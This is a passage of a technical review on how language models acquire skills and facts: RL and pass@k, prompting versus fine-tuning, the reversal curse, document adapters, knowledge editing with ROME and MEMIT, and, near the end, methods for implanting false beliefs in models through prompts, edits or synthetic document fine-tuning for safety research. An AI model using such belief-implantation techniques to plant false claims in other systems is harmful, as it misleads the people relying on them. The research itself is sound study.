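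Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how far RL can extend a model's abilities beyond pretraining. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. On problems within that range, RL improved pass@1 but not pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points on harder problems. According to the paper, this gain disappears if the training problems are too far beyond the model's range.

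They also tested whether RL could carry these skills into a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. RL failed when the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. It succeeded at 1%, even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two.

### Longer training and wrong drafts

Longer RL may also help a model reach solutions that it never found by sampling. The best-known example is ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues. Sun and colleagues cite it as evidence that prolonged RL can extend a model's abilities on tasks where the base model does badly, in this case two-dimensional letter puzzles. They caution that ProRL trained on a large mixture of problems, so it is hard to tell why the model improved.

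The effect of RL also depends on earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a pretraining checkpoint and improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When supervised fine-tuning came first, RL still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. In *KARL* (2026), a model trained with RL on information-search tasks did better with two attempts than its base model, GLM 4.5 Air, did with sixteen. Neither comparison used enough attempts to show whether the base models would eventually catch up.

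*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* used RL to train Mathstral-7B on prompts that paired each problem with a wrong solution to a different problem, written by the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The test prompts contained no wrong solutions. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved within 1,024 attempts.

| | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 58.4 | 62.7 |
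| After ordinary RL | 66.9 | 61.6 |
| After RL with wrong drafts | 72.6 | 71.7 |

Much of the improvement depends on the prompt format. When both models used Mathstral's usual format, the model trained by RL with wrong drafts scored only about 3 points higher than the original model in each year. On AIME 2024, it did worse than the model trained by ordinary RL.

On 13 of the 60 problems from 2025 and 2026, the original model never succeeded and the trained model succeeded at least once. In the best case, a problem about the divisors of 17017^17, the original model failed all 4,096 attempts, while the trained model succeeded 74 times, and the solution printed in the paper is sound. On another problem, successes rose from 0 to 6, but random guessing would produce about 4, and the printed solution is wrong. A check of 239 correct answers from the two models found flawed reasoning in 96.7%. At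 least one of the 13 gains seems real, but many of the others could be luck.

### What training had to build on

In the clearest successes, training had at least one of three aids. Distillation supplied complete solutions from outside. Manufactoria's partial credit rewarded progress before the model could finish a puzzle. In the composition experiments, the model already knew the parts, and some training problems were easy enough for it to solve occasionally. The case of the wrong drafts fits this pattern least well because the drafts contained no useful solutions, but the divisor problem needed only factorisation and modular arithmetic, which Mathstral could probably do already.

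Qu tested three small language models on synthetic tasks and found that a model could reliably carry out every part of a task and still not improve under RL, because it never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined problems, the model solved some of them, and RL then improved it substantially.

Qu therefore recommends measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete solution and how well it does each part separately. If complete solutions already appear, ordinary RL can make them more frequent. If the model can do the parts but never combines them, it needs worked examples of combining them, easier problems or rewards for intermediate steps. If it can't do the parts, it first needs to learn them through supervised fine-tuning or distillation. But a failure on the parts may be misleading, because the tester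 may have split the task wrongly or left out context the model needs.

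## New facts: putting them in the prompt or training them in

Sampling and steering cannot reliably supply an arbitrary fact that a model has never seen. A model can sometimes build a new skill by combining abilities it already has, but it cannot work out an arbitrary fact that way. Suppose a company changes the six-digit code for its storeroom. A model that has never seen the new code has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it, and taking a vote over many guesses does not improve the odds. Repeated sampling could find the code if the user tried every guess on the door, but then the information would come from testing the guesses. Steering can produce the code only if someone who knows it trains a vector on it.

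A new fact has to come from outside the model, through the prompt or through training. A person can type it into the prompt, or a retrieval program can search a collection of documents and add passages that match the question. Training puts the fact into the weights, either by fine-tuning on text that contains it or by a knowledge edit.

### The same facts by both routes

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts in two ways. They either fine-tuned the model on the training text and then asked questions without it, or put the text in the prompt. For the largest datasets, they included only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because accuracy fell as prompts grew. The facts were about fictional people or nonsense words, so the model could not have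 learned them in pretraining.

| Training text | Test | After fine-tuning | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities | Pick the name that fits a description, after seeing only the name first | Near zero | Nearly perfect |
| 100 comparisons of nonsense things, each in 10 examples | Reverse the comparison | Lower | Noticeably higher |
| 69 pairs of premises | Draw the conclusion | Above chance | Much higher |
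| 2,200 short articles on 110 nonsense categories | Reverse facts or combine them | Above chance on reversals | Higher |
| The same articles, for categories with one stated fact | Infer everything that follows from that fact | Poor | Barely better |

In one comparison, the model learns that femp are more dangerous than glon and then has to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. The premises that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon imply that all troff are yomp.

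The near-zero score on the celebrities is worse than guessing, which would score 25% with four names to choose from. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come last in some training examples, whatever the description. So part of the failure is a bias towards certain names, and a fairer test would train the model to produce all the names.

Fine-tuning did generalise when other facts supported the answer. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may not be able to infer directly that eagles are birds. But if the training text also includes the fact that eagles have wings, the model has another way to connect eagles with birds. The nonsense categories came from a real hierarchy of animals and objects, so they had many such connections.

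The prompt's advantage also has limits. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy with the text in the prompt fell considerably. On some tests, including the syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the text in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

### The reversal curse

The celebrity result is an example of the *reversal curse*, Berglund and colleagues' name for the failure of models trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A". *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives a simple case. A model that has learned from training that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone answers correctly when asked for Tom Smith's wife, but usually fails when asked for Mary Stone's husband.

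The training objective explains much of this. *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each training sentence as a set of exercises in predicting the next token from the text before it. In the sentence about the Smiths, one exercise has the answer "Mary", after the words "Tom Smith's wife is". The question "Whom did Tom Smith marry?" has the same answer, so training on the sentence also helps the model answer it. The reverse question has the answer "Tom", and no exercise in the sentence makes that name more likely after "Mary Stone's husband is". When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can attend to both names, and it has already learned how husbands and wives are related.

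Wang and Sun show that the transformer design doesn't make reversal impossible. They trained small transformers on facts in which each person and relation had its own vector instead of a name made of tokens. The training data included both directions of the facts about some people but only one direction for others, and the models had to infer the missing direction. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

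Models start to have trouble generalising when people have names made of tokens. Wang and Sun suggest two causes. First, a transformer represents a person in its lower layers when reading the name and in its upper layers when predicting it, and may not connect the two representations. Second, people whose names share tokens activate overlapping parts of the network, so an update meant for one also changes the other. In their experiments with artificial two-token names, generalisation got worse as more people shared each token.

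### Training on the conclusions as well

Since the model can draw these inferences from a prompt, it can also write them down as training data. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model do this in two ways. It rephrased and reversed each sentence in isolation, and it read the whole training set along with one document and listed everything that followed from that document. They then fine-tuned on the original and new text together.

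This brought accuracy on the celebrity reversals close to what it was with the text in the prompt, and on the nonsense categories often raised it higher. But the prompt for rewriting single sentences included examples of reversals, so the new text probably stated many of the facts the tests asked about. The fine-tuned model may have learned each fact twice, once in each direction, without getting better at reversing facts. A developer who uses this method has to anticipate the kinds of questions people will ask.

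### Reasoning over facts in the weights

A model that can think before it answers can also recall the facts it needs, write them into its context and combine them there. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this. They first fine-tuned it on 7,140 documents about 350 nonsense categories. A stronger model then wrote a few examples of useful reasoning based on ten questions. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on 974 questions.

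The researchers also fine-tuned the model on another 7,140 documents, with different names and some different kinds of property, but left these out of the reinforcement learning to test whether the model had learned a general way of using stored facts. For comparison, they trained models on the original text, either alone or with added inferences. These models also received reinforcement learning, but answered without reasoning first.

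Reasoning helped most when the answer required combining several stored facts. On syllogisms from the first set of documents, the reasoning model did about as well as a model with the whole training set in its prompt, and clearly better than the model trained on added inferences. It did about as well on the second set. The added inferences, which Chaudhry and colleagues had generated only for the first set, gave no measurable improvement on the second. A developer could generate more for the second set, but would have to do this for every new collection, whereas the reasoning carried over without further work.

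Strict reversals, in which no other stored facts lead to the answer, remained much harder. On the first set, the model trained on added inferences did better than the reasoning model, probably because its training text contained the test questions almost word for word. On the second set, the reasoning model did better than the model trained on added inferences, but still much worse than the model with the text in its prompt.

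A version of the celebrity test shows why. Chaudhry and colleagues removed the bias towards certain names by also training the model to produce random names from the full list of 120. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed, even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model sometimes succeeded by trial and error. When asked who swam with a mythical Kraken, it recalled celebrities and what each was famous for, one by one, until it found a match. This search only required going from name to description, the direction the model had learned.

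The method works only if the model happens to produce the right name and then recalls that person's description correctly, and its recall was often unreliable. Success on a single attempt therefore stayed low. With 120 names, the model can at least go through a good part of the list, which would be infeasible with 100,000. When the text is in the prompt, the model can find the description and read off the name beside it.

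### When fine-tuning finds what the prompt doesn't reveal

Fine-tuning has done better than prompting in some experiments. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between real cities and a place called "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but none of the training examples named it, and the real cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. They trained each copy of the model on five such places, with 5,045 examples for each.

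The fine-tuned models were right 56% of the time on average when asked directly which city the code name stood for, without any written reasoning. They could also use the answer to pick a typical food of the unknown place from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, giving the correct one an average probability of 57%.

Other tasks required the models to combine many more examples. Some models were trained only on individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. They were poor at stating the bias, but the probabilities they gave to the two options were enough to tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had been trained on. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as x + 14, could often write the function's definition. Many could also work backwards from an output to the input, although they were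 trained only in the forward direction. This doesn't contradict the reversal curse, because a model that has identified the function as x + 14 can find the input by subtraction, which it had already learned.

When given the same kinds of example in its prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the city and coin tasks, and it did worse on every task than after fine-tuning. The comparison was uneven, though, because the prompts contained at most 200 examples, against thousands in training, and the model was not allowed to reason before answering. The number of examples may not have mattered much, since going from 10 to 200 barely helped. But a model that could write out its reasoning might have solved the city and coin tasks from the prompt. Three accurate distances are normally enough to locate a city. In 200 flips, one coin would give about 140 heads and the other about 160, with a standard deviation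 of about 6, so counting would usually tell them apart. Treutlein and colleagues also point out that they chose the tasks to demonstrate inference from training data and made no effort to improve the prompts.

Newer models still have some trouble with this kind of inference. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could use a hidden structure, such as points arranged along a line, that they had to work out from their prompt. Many frontier reasoning models did much better than open models, but none solved the task completely. Most did reasonably well when the prompt stated the structure directly.

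Fine-tuning may succeed on such tasks because it has little to add. Wang and colleagues, who used a trained vector to identify "City 12345", suggest that the model already represents the city or function and that training only steers towards it. In their experiments with Gemma 3 12B, the model almost never identified the city or function after LoRA on all layers, but succeeded much more often after LoRA on one well-chosen layer. They think the smaller adapter was less prone to overfitting.

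### Many versions of the same fact

Most organisations that want to train facts into a model have ordinary documents, which may mention a fact only once. Training repeatedly on that one sentence is a poor way to teach the fact. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen 2 1.5B on 1,000 invented biographies, each with five facts such as a birthplace and an employer. Models trained on three differently worded versions of each biography answered questions about the facts much more accurately than models trained on one.

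Automatic rewording can introduce errors, so Zhu and colleagues also tried changing only the layout, for example by adding quotation marks or altering the spacing. Combined with a training method designed to improve generalisation, these changes produced significant gains without risking factual errors.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, worked on a larger scale, with 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Training Llama 3 8B on this text made it slightly worse at answering questions about the articles and books. They suggest that heavy training on such a narrow set of texts damaged the model's general command of English, and that the text presented each fact in too few ways. Having a model rephrase the articles repeatedly helped, but each further version soon helped less.

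The EntiGraph method has GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and ideas in each article, then write about how pairs and groups of three are related. This produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for every token of source text. After training on them, Llama 3 8B answered 56.2% of 4,609 multiple-choice questions correctly without the articles in its prompt. Each doubling of the amount of generated text raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

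The method helps because it states connections that the source leaves implicit. If one chapter connects A with B and another connects B with C, a passage about A and C can state how those two are connected. In a simplified version of Yang and colleagues' mathematical model, the chance that a given connection has appeared grows with the number of passages just as pass@k grows with the number of attempts. If each passage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stating a connection, that connection has probably appeared after 1,000 passages. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the probability that it has appeared by then is only about 1%. Progress slows down because the easy connections appear early and the rest take many more passages. It eventually stops because the method can't state anything that doesn't follow from the source.

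Yang and colleagues also ran a retrieval system on the same questions. The table shows the percentage answered correctly.

| Llama 3 8B | Without the articles | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.5 | 60.4 |
| After training on synthetic text | 56.2 | 62.6 |

Training alone gave 80% of the gain from retrieval, and combining the two scored 2.2 points higher than retrieval alone. The test was close to the best case for retrieval, since the eight passages returned included one from the right article for 99.6% of the questions. Training might compare better on a collection that is harder to search. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the synthetic text from the articles, so Llama may have learned from GPT-4 Turbo's interpretation as well as from the facts.

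### Turning a document into an adapter

Generating and training on hundreds of tokens for every token of source text is too slow for a document that someone has just opened. In *context distillation*, which is quicker, the model answers questions with the document in its prompt, and a copy without the document learns to give the same answers. This still takes a minute or more per document, most of it spent writing questions and training on them.

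*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) replaces this training with a single calculation by a *hypernetwork*, a network that produces weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes the activations that the document causes in each layer of the model and produces a small LoRA for that layer. It learns to do this through context distillation on a very large number of documents. Once trained, it can produce a LoRA for a new document in less than a second, and the model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

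The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions about long documents. Scores are relative to the same model's score with the document in its prompt, and the times exclude training the hypernetwork.

| Method | Relative score | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86% | 0.2 seconds |
| Context distillation with 25 generated questions | 75% | 465 seconds |
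| Context distillation on the test question itself | 90% | 40 seconds |

On SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages, Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the score Gemma gets with the passage in its prompt. Charakorn and colleagues also hid a four-digit number in long filler texts, and the adapter let Gemma recall it almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times Gemma's context window. But a four-digit number is only about 13 bits of information, so this result is weak evidence of how much of an ordinary document an adapter can hold.

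*Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) independently tested the released system. On 400 SQuAD questions, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.882 with the passage in its prompt and 0.755 with the adapter, where 1 means an exact match with the reference answer. Among the adapter's wrong answers to questions the model could answer from the text, 46% were correct for a different question about the same passage, as when a question about someone's birthplace gets their place of death. The adapter had apparently stored the right kind of information but not reliably connected it to the question.

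Accuracy fell sharply with several documents, because Doc-to-LoRA adds all their adapters together regardless of the question. When the texts were in the prompt instead, irrelevant documents did little harm. To find where the adapters interfere, Derehag applied all of them in the first eight layers and only the relevant one in the rest. The score was 0.611 with eight documents but 0.111 with sixteen, so with sixteen documents, interference in the early layers alone ruined most answers.

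Loading only the relevant adapter would avoid the interference, but that requires finding the relevant document first, which is what retrieval does. *Latent Merger* (2026) instead combines the hypernetwork's internal representations of several documents and produces one adapter of fixed size. Derehag had some success with a similar idea, turning a user's whole stored profile into a single adapter. With the adapter, the model scored 39.1% on multiple-choice questions about users' preferences, compared with 39.0% with the same profile as text. But both versions also had retrieved conversations in the prompt, and the adapter saved only a modest number of tokens.

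Neither study of Doc-to-LoRA ran a full retrieval system on these question sets. Putting the passage in the prompt is equivalent to using a retriever that always finds the right passage. A real retriever would do somewhat worse, and if it often missed the passage, the gap between it and the adapter would be smaller.

Newer designs mainly change how the adapter is produced. *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the language model's frozen weights in the hypernetwork, and *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the weights for all layers together instead of one layer at a time. *Internalizer* (2026) applies the approach to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. With its adapters, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in documents new to the hypernetwork, about 22 percentage points more than without them. This is much easier than answering a question,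 because the model had the correct preceding text at each step, and accuracy on real tasks has not yet been measured.

### Look up, combine or recall

For looking something up, putting the text in the prompt works better than training it into the weights. It gave better answers than synthetic training did on the 265 articles and than an adapter did on SQuAD, and it avoids the reversal curse.

When a question requires combining several facts, it is better to put them all in the prompt and let the model reason before it answers. If they don't fit, the alternatives are to train on text that spells out the likely combinations, or to train the model to recall facts and reason over them. When the evidence is spread over thousands of small observations, a fine-tuned model can find a pattern that the model misses in a prompt, though if the observations are distances or coin flips, an ordinary calculation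 would be more reliable.

The way to have a model recall facts without the text in its prompt is to train it on many different accounts of them, including every direction in which people are likely to ask, and then test it with questions that the training text doesn't answer word for word. An adapter generated from a document is a faster substitute when one document is enough and some wrong answers are acceptable.

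## Editing facts directly in the weights

Training a fact into a model usually takes many versions of the statement. A knowledge edit instead starts from one statement, such as "The Space Needle is in Paris", and calculates a change to the weights that makes the model complete the sentence that way. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

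To decide where to edit, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements. Adding noise to the token vectors of the subject's name cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one activation at a time to its original value. Restoring the activation in layer 15 at the last token of the name brought back 8.7 of those points. At that position, the MLP steps mattered far more than the attention steps. They concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

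A successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) cites Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that editing often works equally well in layers that the test used to locate the fact does not pick out.

### Rewriting one entry in a table

The last step of an MLP multiplies a vector k by a matrix W. Meng and colleagues treat W as a table in which the key k identifies the subject and the value Wk holds the information retrieved about it. They look for a new matrix Ŵ that returns a chosen value v for the key k and changes the values of other keys as little as possible.

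The edit adds to W the product of a column vector u and a row vector a^T. As with a rank-1 LoRA, the effect on an input x is u(a·x), a push along u that depends on the overlap between x and a. For the edited key to return v, Wk + u(a·k) must equal v, so u = (v − Wk)/(a·k). The output for any key x is then

Ŵx = Wx + [(a·x)/(a·k)] × (v − Wk).

The edit adds some multiple of the same correction, v − Wk, to the output for every key. The multiple is 1 for the edited key and 0 for any key at right angles to a.

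Suppose W leaves every vector unchanged, and the key (1, 0) should return (3, 2) instead of (1, 0). The correction is (2, 2). The simplest choice, a = k, gives a new matrix with rows (3, 0) and (2, 1). The table shows how this update and the weighted version that ROME uses affect three keys.

| Key | Value before | After the simple edit | After the weighted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
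| (0, 1), at right angles to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.29) |
| (0.8, 0.6), similar to it | (0.8, 0.6) | (2.4, 2.2) | (1.98, 1.78) |

The simple edit doesn't change the output for the orthogonal key, but it applies 80% of the correction to the output for the similar key. ROME instead uses the vector a that minimizes the total squared change in the outputs for a large sample of keys from Wikipedia text. If C is the sum of k_i k_i^T over those keys, this total is proportional to a^T C a/(a·k)², which is smallest when a = C^(−1)k.

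The last column applies this to the example, assuming that the other two keys are equally common. The similar key now receives 59% of the correction, but the orthogonal key receives −35%. The sum of the squares of these fractions falls from 0.64 to 0.47. No edit of this matrix could have left both of their values unchanged, because (0.8, 0.6) is a combination of the other two keys, so its value must be the same combination of their values. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to keep them apart.

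In a language model, k is the average of the keys that the subject's name produces when it follows each of 50 short random texts. A brief search by gradient descent finds v. When this vector replaces the MLP's output, it should make the model produce "Paris" while leaving its continuation of "Space Needle is a" much the same. The weights change only after this search, in a single step.

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), makes many edits at once by spreading them over several layers. AlphaEdit, a later method, removes the part of each change that would affect a set of protected keys. Neither ROME nor MEMIT links the two directions of a fact, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits, a limitation similar to the reversal curse.

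### Why early scores misled

Researchers usually test four things after an edit: the edited statement, rewordings of it, facts that should not change, and facts that follow from the edit. Meng and colleagues tested the first three on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements from their CounterFact dataset. After editing with ROME, the new answer was more probable than the old one for essentially all the edited statements and 96.4% of the rewordings. For unedited facts about similar subjects, the right answer was still more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer did as well on the edited statements, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4%.

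One edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model then described him as working with a fellow physician. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, a mistake it had also made before the edit.

These scores only compare the probabilities of two answers. Much of the later work used *teacher forcing*, a test that looks stricter but also helps the model. If the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the software feeds the model each correct token before it predicts the next, so an early mistake doesn't carry over into later predictions. The software also stops after the right number of tokens, so the test misses anything the model would have added.

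In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let edited models answer freely. They took questions the model had got wrong from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited in the correct answers. Six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work. Harder questions can't explain the drop, because ROME scored 95.5% under the old test and 58.5% under the new one on the same questions. On reworded questions, ROME scored 41.1%.

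ROME's score on Llama-3-8B fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the stopping rule let the model continue past the length of the target. With a task instruction, the drop was smaller, from 78.3% to 55.6%. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model gave the target answer, April 1st, and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others repeated the right name over and over. Part of the drop therefore occurs because the models fail to stop, not because they fail to store the fact, though the answers are poor either way.

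Repeated editing did much more damage. After 1,000 edits made one at a time with ROME or MEMIT, each of three models answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. Later edits disrupted earlier ones. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in one batch, but accuracy still stayed below 30%. Singh also saw ROME collapse on GPT-2 XL within 25 edits, but found no such loss with MEMIT on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The number of edits a model can tolerate evidently depends on the method and the set-up.

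### Whether consequences follow

A model that has really learned a new fact should change its answers to questions that depend on that fact. MQuAKE, a set of such *multi-hop* questions, includes a case with two edits. One makes the football coach Fernando Santos a citizen of the United Kingdom instead of Portugal, and the other makes Emmerson Mnangagwa the United Kingdom's head of state. The model must then name the head of state of the country where Santos is a citizen.

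*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) reports that plain fine-tuning beat the specialised editors on these questions. The researchers tested Llama-3-8B on 3,000 cases and counted how often the new answer was more probable than the old one.

| Method | New answer more probable (%) |
|---|---|
| No edit | 29.2 |
| MEMIT | 33.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 40.2 |
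| ROME | 42.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 71.7 |
| COIN (fine-tuning with two added constraints) | 75.9 |

Zhou and colleagues credit their fine-tuning results to training on the full text of each statement, instead of only the answer, and to changing a deeper layer. The evidence for the deeper layer is stronger. Training the first layer instead lowered the score from 71.7% to 47.0%, while training on the answer alone lowered it only to 71.3%. Training on the full text did raise the share of responses that exactly matched the expected answer, from 0.4% to 5.6%. That is still far below 71.7%, though exact matching is a strict test that rejects a correct answer inside a longer sentence.

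An edit can also get a high probability score because it has spread too far. In the Santos example, "Mnangagwa" is both the final answer and the target of one of the edits, so fine-tuning that made the name more likely everywhere would pass even if the model did no reasoning.

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of spillover. After fine-tuning on a fact, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters preferred the edited answer to the correct one on 88% to nearly 100% of questions on other facts about the same subject.

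They also asked multi-hop questions in ordinary chat and let the models reply freely. Another language model scored the replies for agreement with the edited fact, and they converted the scores to a 0–100 scale.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
| MEMIT | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |

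Here ROME did best and fine-tuning did much worse, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found. The two studies used different questions and scoring, and probably different fine-tuning settings, so they don't show which method is better in general. The chat results are closer to what a user would see.

ROME does well in chat because the model can write down the edited fact and reason from it. The edited Qwen model stated the intermediate fact before the final answer in 81.3% of its correct answers. Older tests required the final answer immediately, so the model couldn't state the intermediate fact first. Most replies got either full marks (57%) or zero (24%).

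ROME's edits also spill over to other facts about the same subject. On 51–67% of questions about those facts, the edited models gave the edited answer a higher probability than the correct one. If the layer works like a table of keys and values, the likely reason is that the key identifies the subject but not the question. A question about who designed the Space Needle then uses nearly the same key as a question about its location, so the layer returns the value made to produce "Paris" for both. CounterFact did not measure this because its check on unrelated facts uses other subjects, such as Millikan for an edit about Curie.

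### Attempts to spread an edit

Ye and colleagues argue that the difficulty is inherent in the task. An edit specifies one statement, and countless settings of the weights would satisfy it but produce different outputs elsewhere. The edit's wider effects depend on which of these settings the method reaches.

One remedy, as with reversed facts, is to train on the consequences as well, which takes more training. Another is to constrain the edit. MEMIT-LTI adds three sets of constraints to MEMIT to reduce spillover, but Ye and colleagues got better results on Llama-3.1-8B by changing only the learning rate. MEMIT and many of its successors use a rate of 0.5 when searching for the new value, which produces vectors much larger than the model's normal activations. Lowering the rate to 0.01 brought the vectors back into the normal range.

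COIN, Zhou and colleagues' own method, addresses a weakness of ordinary fine-tuning on paragraphs, which left models much worse at recalling facts near the end of a paragraph than facts near the beginning. Putting the earlier sentences before the question largely restored the probability of the right answer, even when those sentences did not contain it. The models had learned to rely on the preceding text to recall each fact. COIN trains the model to make similar predictions from the whole preceding text and from only the last five or ten tokens. This cut the drop in recall between the first and last facts from 41.8% to 22.9%. COIN also scored about four points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the multi-hop questions.

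### Retrieved text compared with an edit

Putting the new fact in the prompt avoids most of these problems. In August 2026, Singh compared retrieved text with weight editing on RippleEdits, which tests whether a model gets the consequences of an edit right and still knows other facts about the subject. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B after 100 separate edits.

| Method | Consequences of the edit | Other facts about the subject |
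|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4.3 | 37.2 |
| ROME | 16.5 | 10.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| Retrieved text | 45.3 | 40.8 |

Retrieved text scored more than twice as high as the editors on consequences and did no harm to the other facts. After editing with ROME or AlphaEdit, the model lost most of what it had known about the subject. Results on GPT-J were similar. This was a small test by one researcher on fairly old models, and nobody has yet compared retrieval with ROME in Ye and colleagues' chat test, where an edited model can reason its way to the answer. Still, the loss of other facts fits the spillover that Ye and colleagues measured.

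Singh also warns that the most common benchmarks can't test whether a system ignores irrelevant edits. On 1,689 questions from CounterFact, WikiUpdate and MQuAKE, a perfect rule for deciding when to use a stored edit scored the same as always using one, because every question required an edited answer. Singh then removed the relevant edit for about half of the questions, and the perfect rule gained 4.2 percentage points. A system that stores edits outside the model could therefore score well on these benchmarks and still apply edits to unrelated questions. Retrieval systems have to make the same decision when a search returns nothing useful.

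### Belief from a prompt, an edit or synthetic documents

People sometimes need a model to treat a new fact as true, not just recite it. Safety researchers, for example, may want to see how a model behaves when it believes a false claim about its situation. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of implanting false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Its 24 claims range from plausible recent events to obvious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

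The researchers had a language model write 20 persuasive versions of the prompt and kept the best. They used AlphaEdit for the direct edit. The third method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, trains the target model on articles, textbook passages and other documents that a language model writes as if the claim were true. For each claim, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

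They tested whether the model used the claim in other tasks. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven and take it into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the claim in a prompt or trained on synthetic documents passed these tests for most claims. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed, often changing one detail without giving a consistent account.

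AlphaEdit is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it is designed for facts with a short subject and a short answer. Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into single-sentence claims. If a sentence had too little context, the model couldn't connect it with the others, but too much context made the key represent the whole phrase instead of the subject. Editing in more versions of each claim didn't help.

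When the model was challenged, beliefs from synthetic documents mostly survived, but those from prompts and edits often did not. The challenges included telling the model that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense, asking it to find the error in a text that made the claim, and having another model argue against it for four turns. But a model that drops a claim from its prompt when someone tells it to trust its own judgement is arguably following instructions. For a true update, that would be a problem only if the challenger were wrong.

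Even training on synthetic documents was less effective for the least plausible claims. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made little difference, and the models rarely changed position partway through.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of belief in the activations. They trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to tell true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims. Whether the claims were implanted by prompting or with synthetic documents, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. A stricter probe, trained on a model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, could pick out most of the false ones, missing only the most plausible claims from synthetic documents.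 This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the others, because the probe may have detected the style of the documents, which used more words of surprise than ordinary web text.

Training on paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for questions about indirect consequences. Adding well-known people and institutions to make the documents seem more authoritative made little difference.

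### Teaching a model to believe its prompt

The main drawback of synthetic documents is that every new claim needs another round of training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) tried to train one model to believe any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, putting the relevant claim between the markers before each document, and tested it on claims it had not seen.

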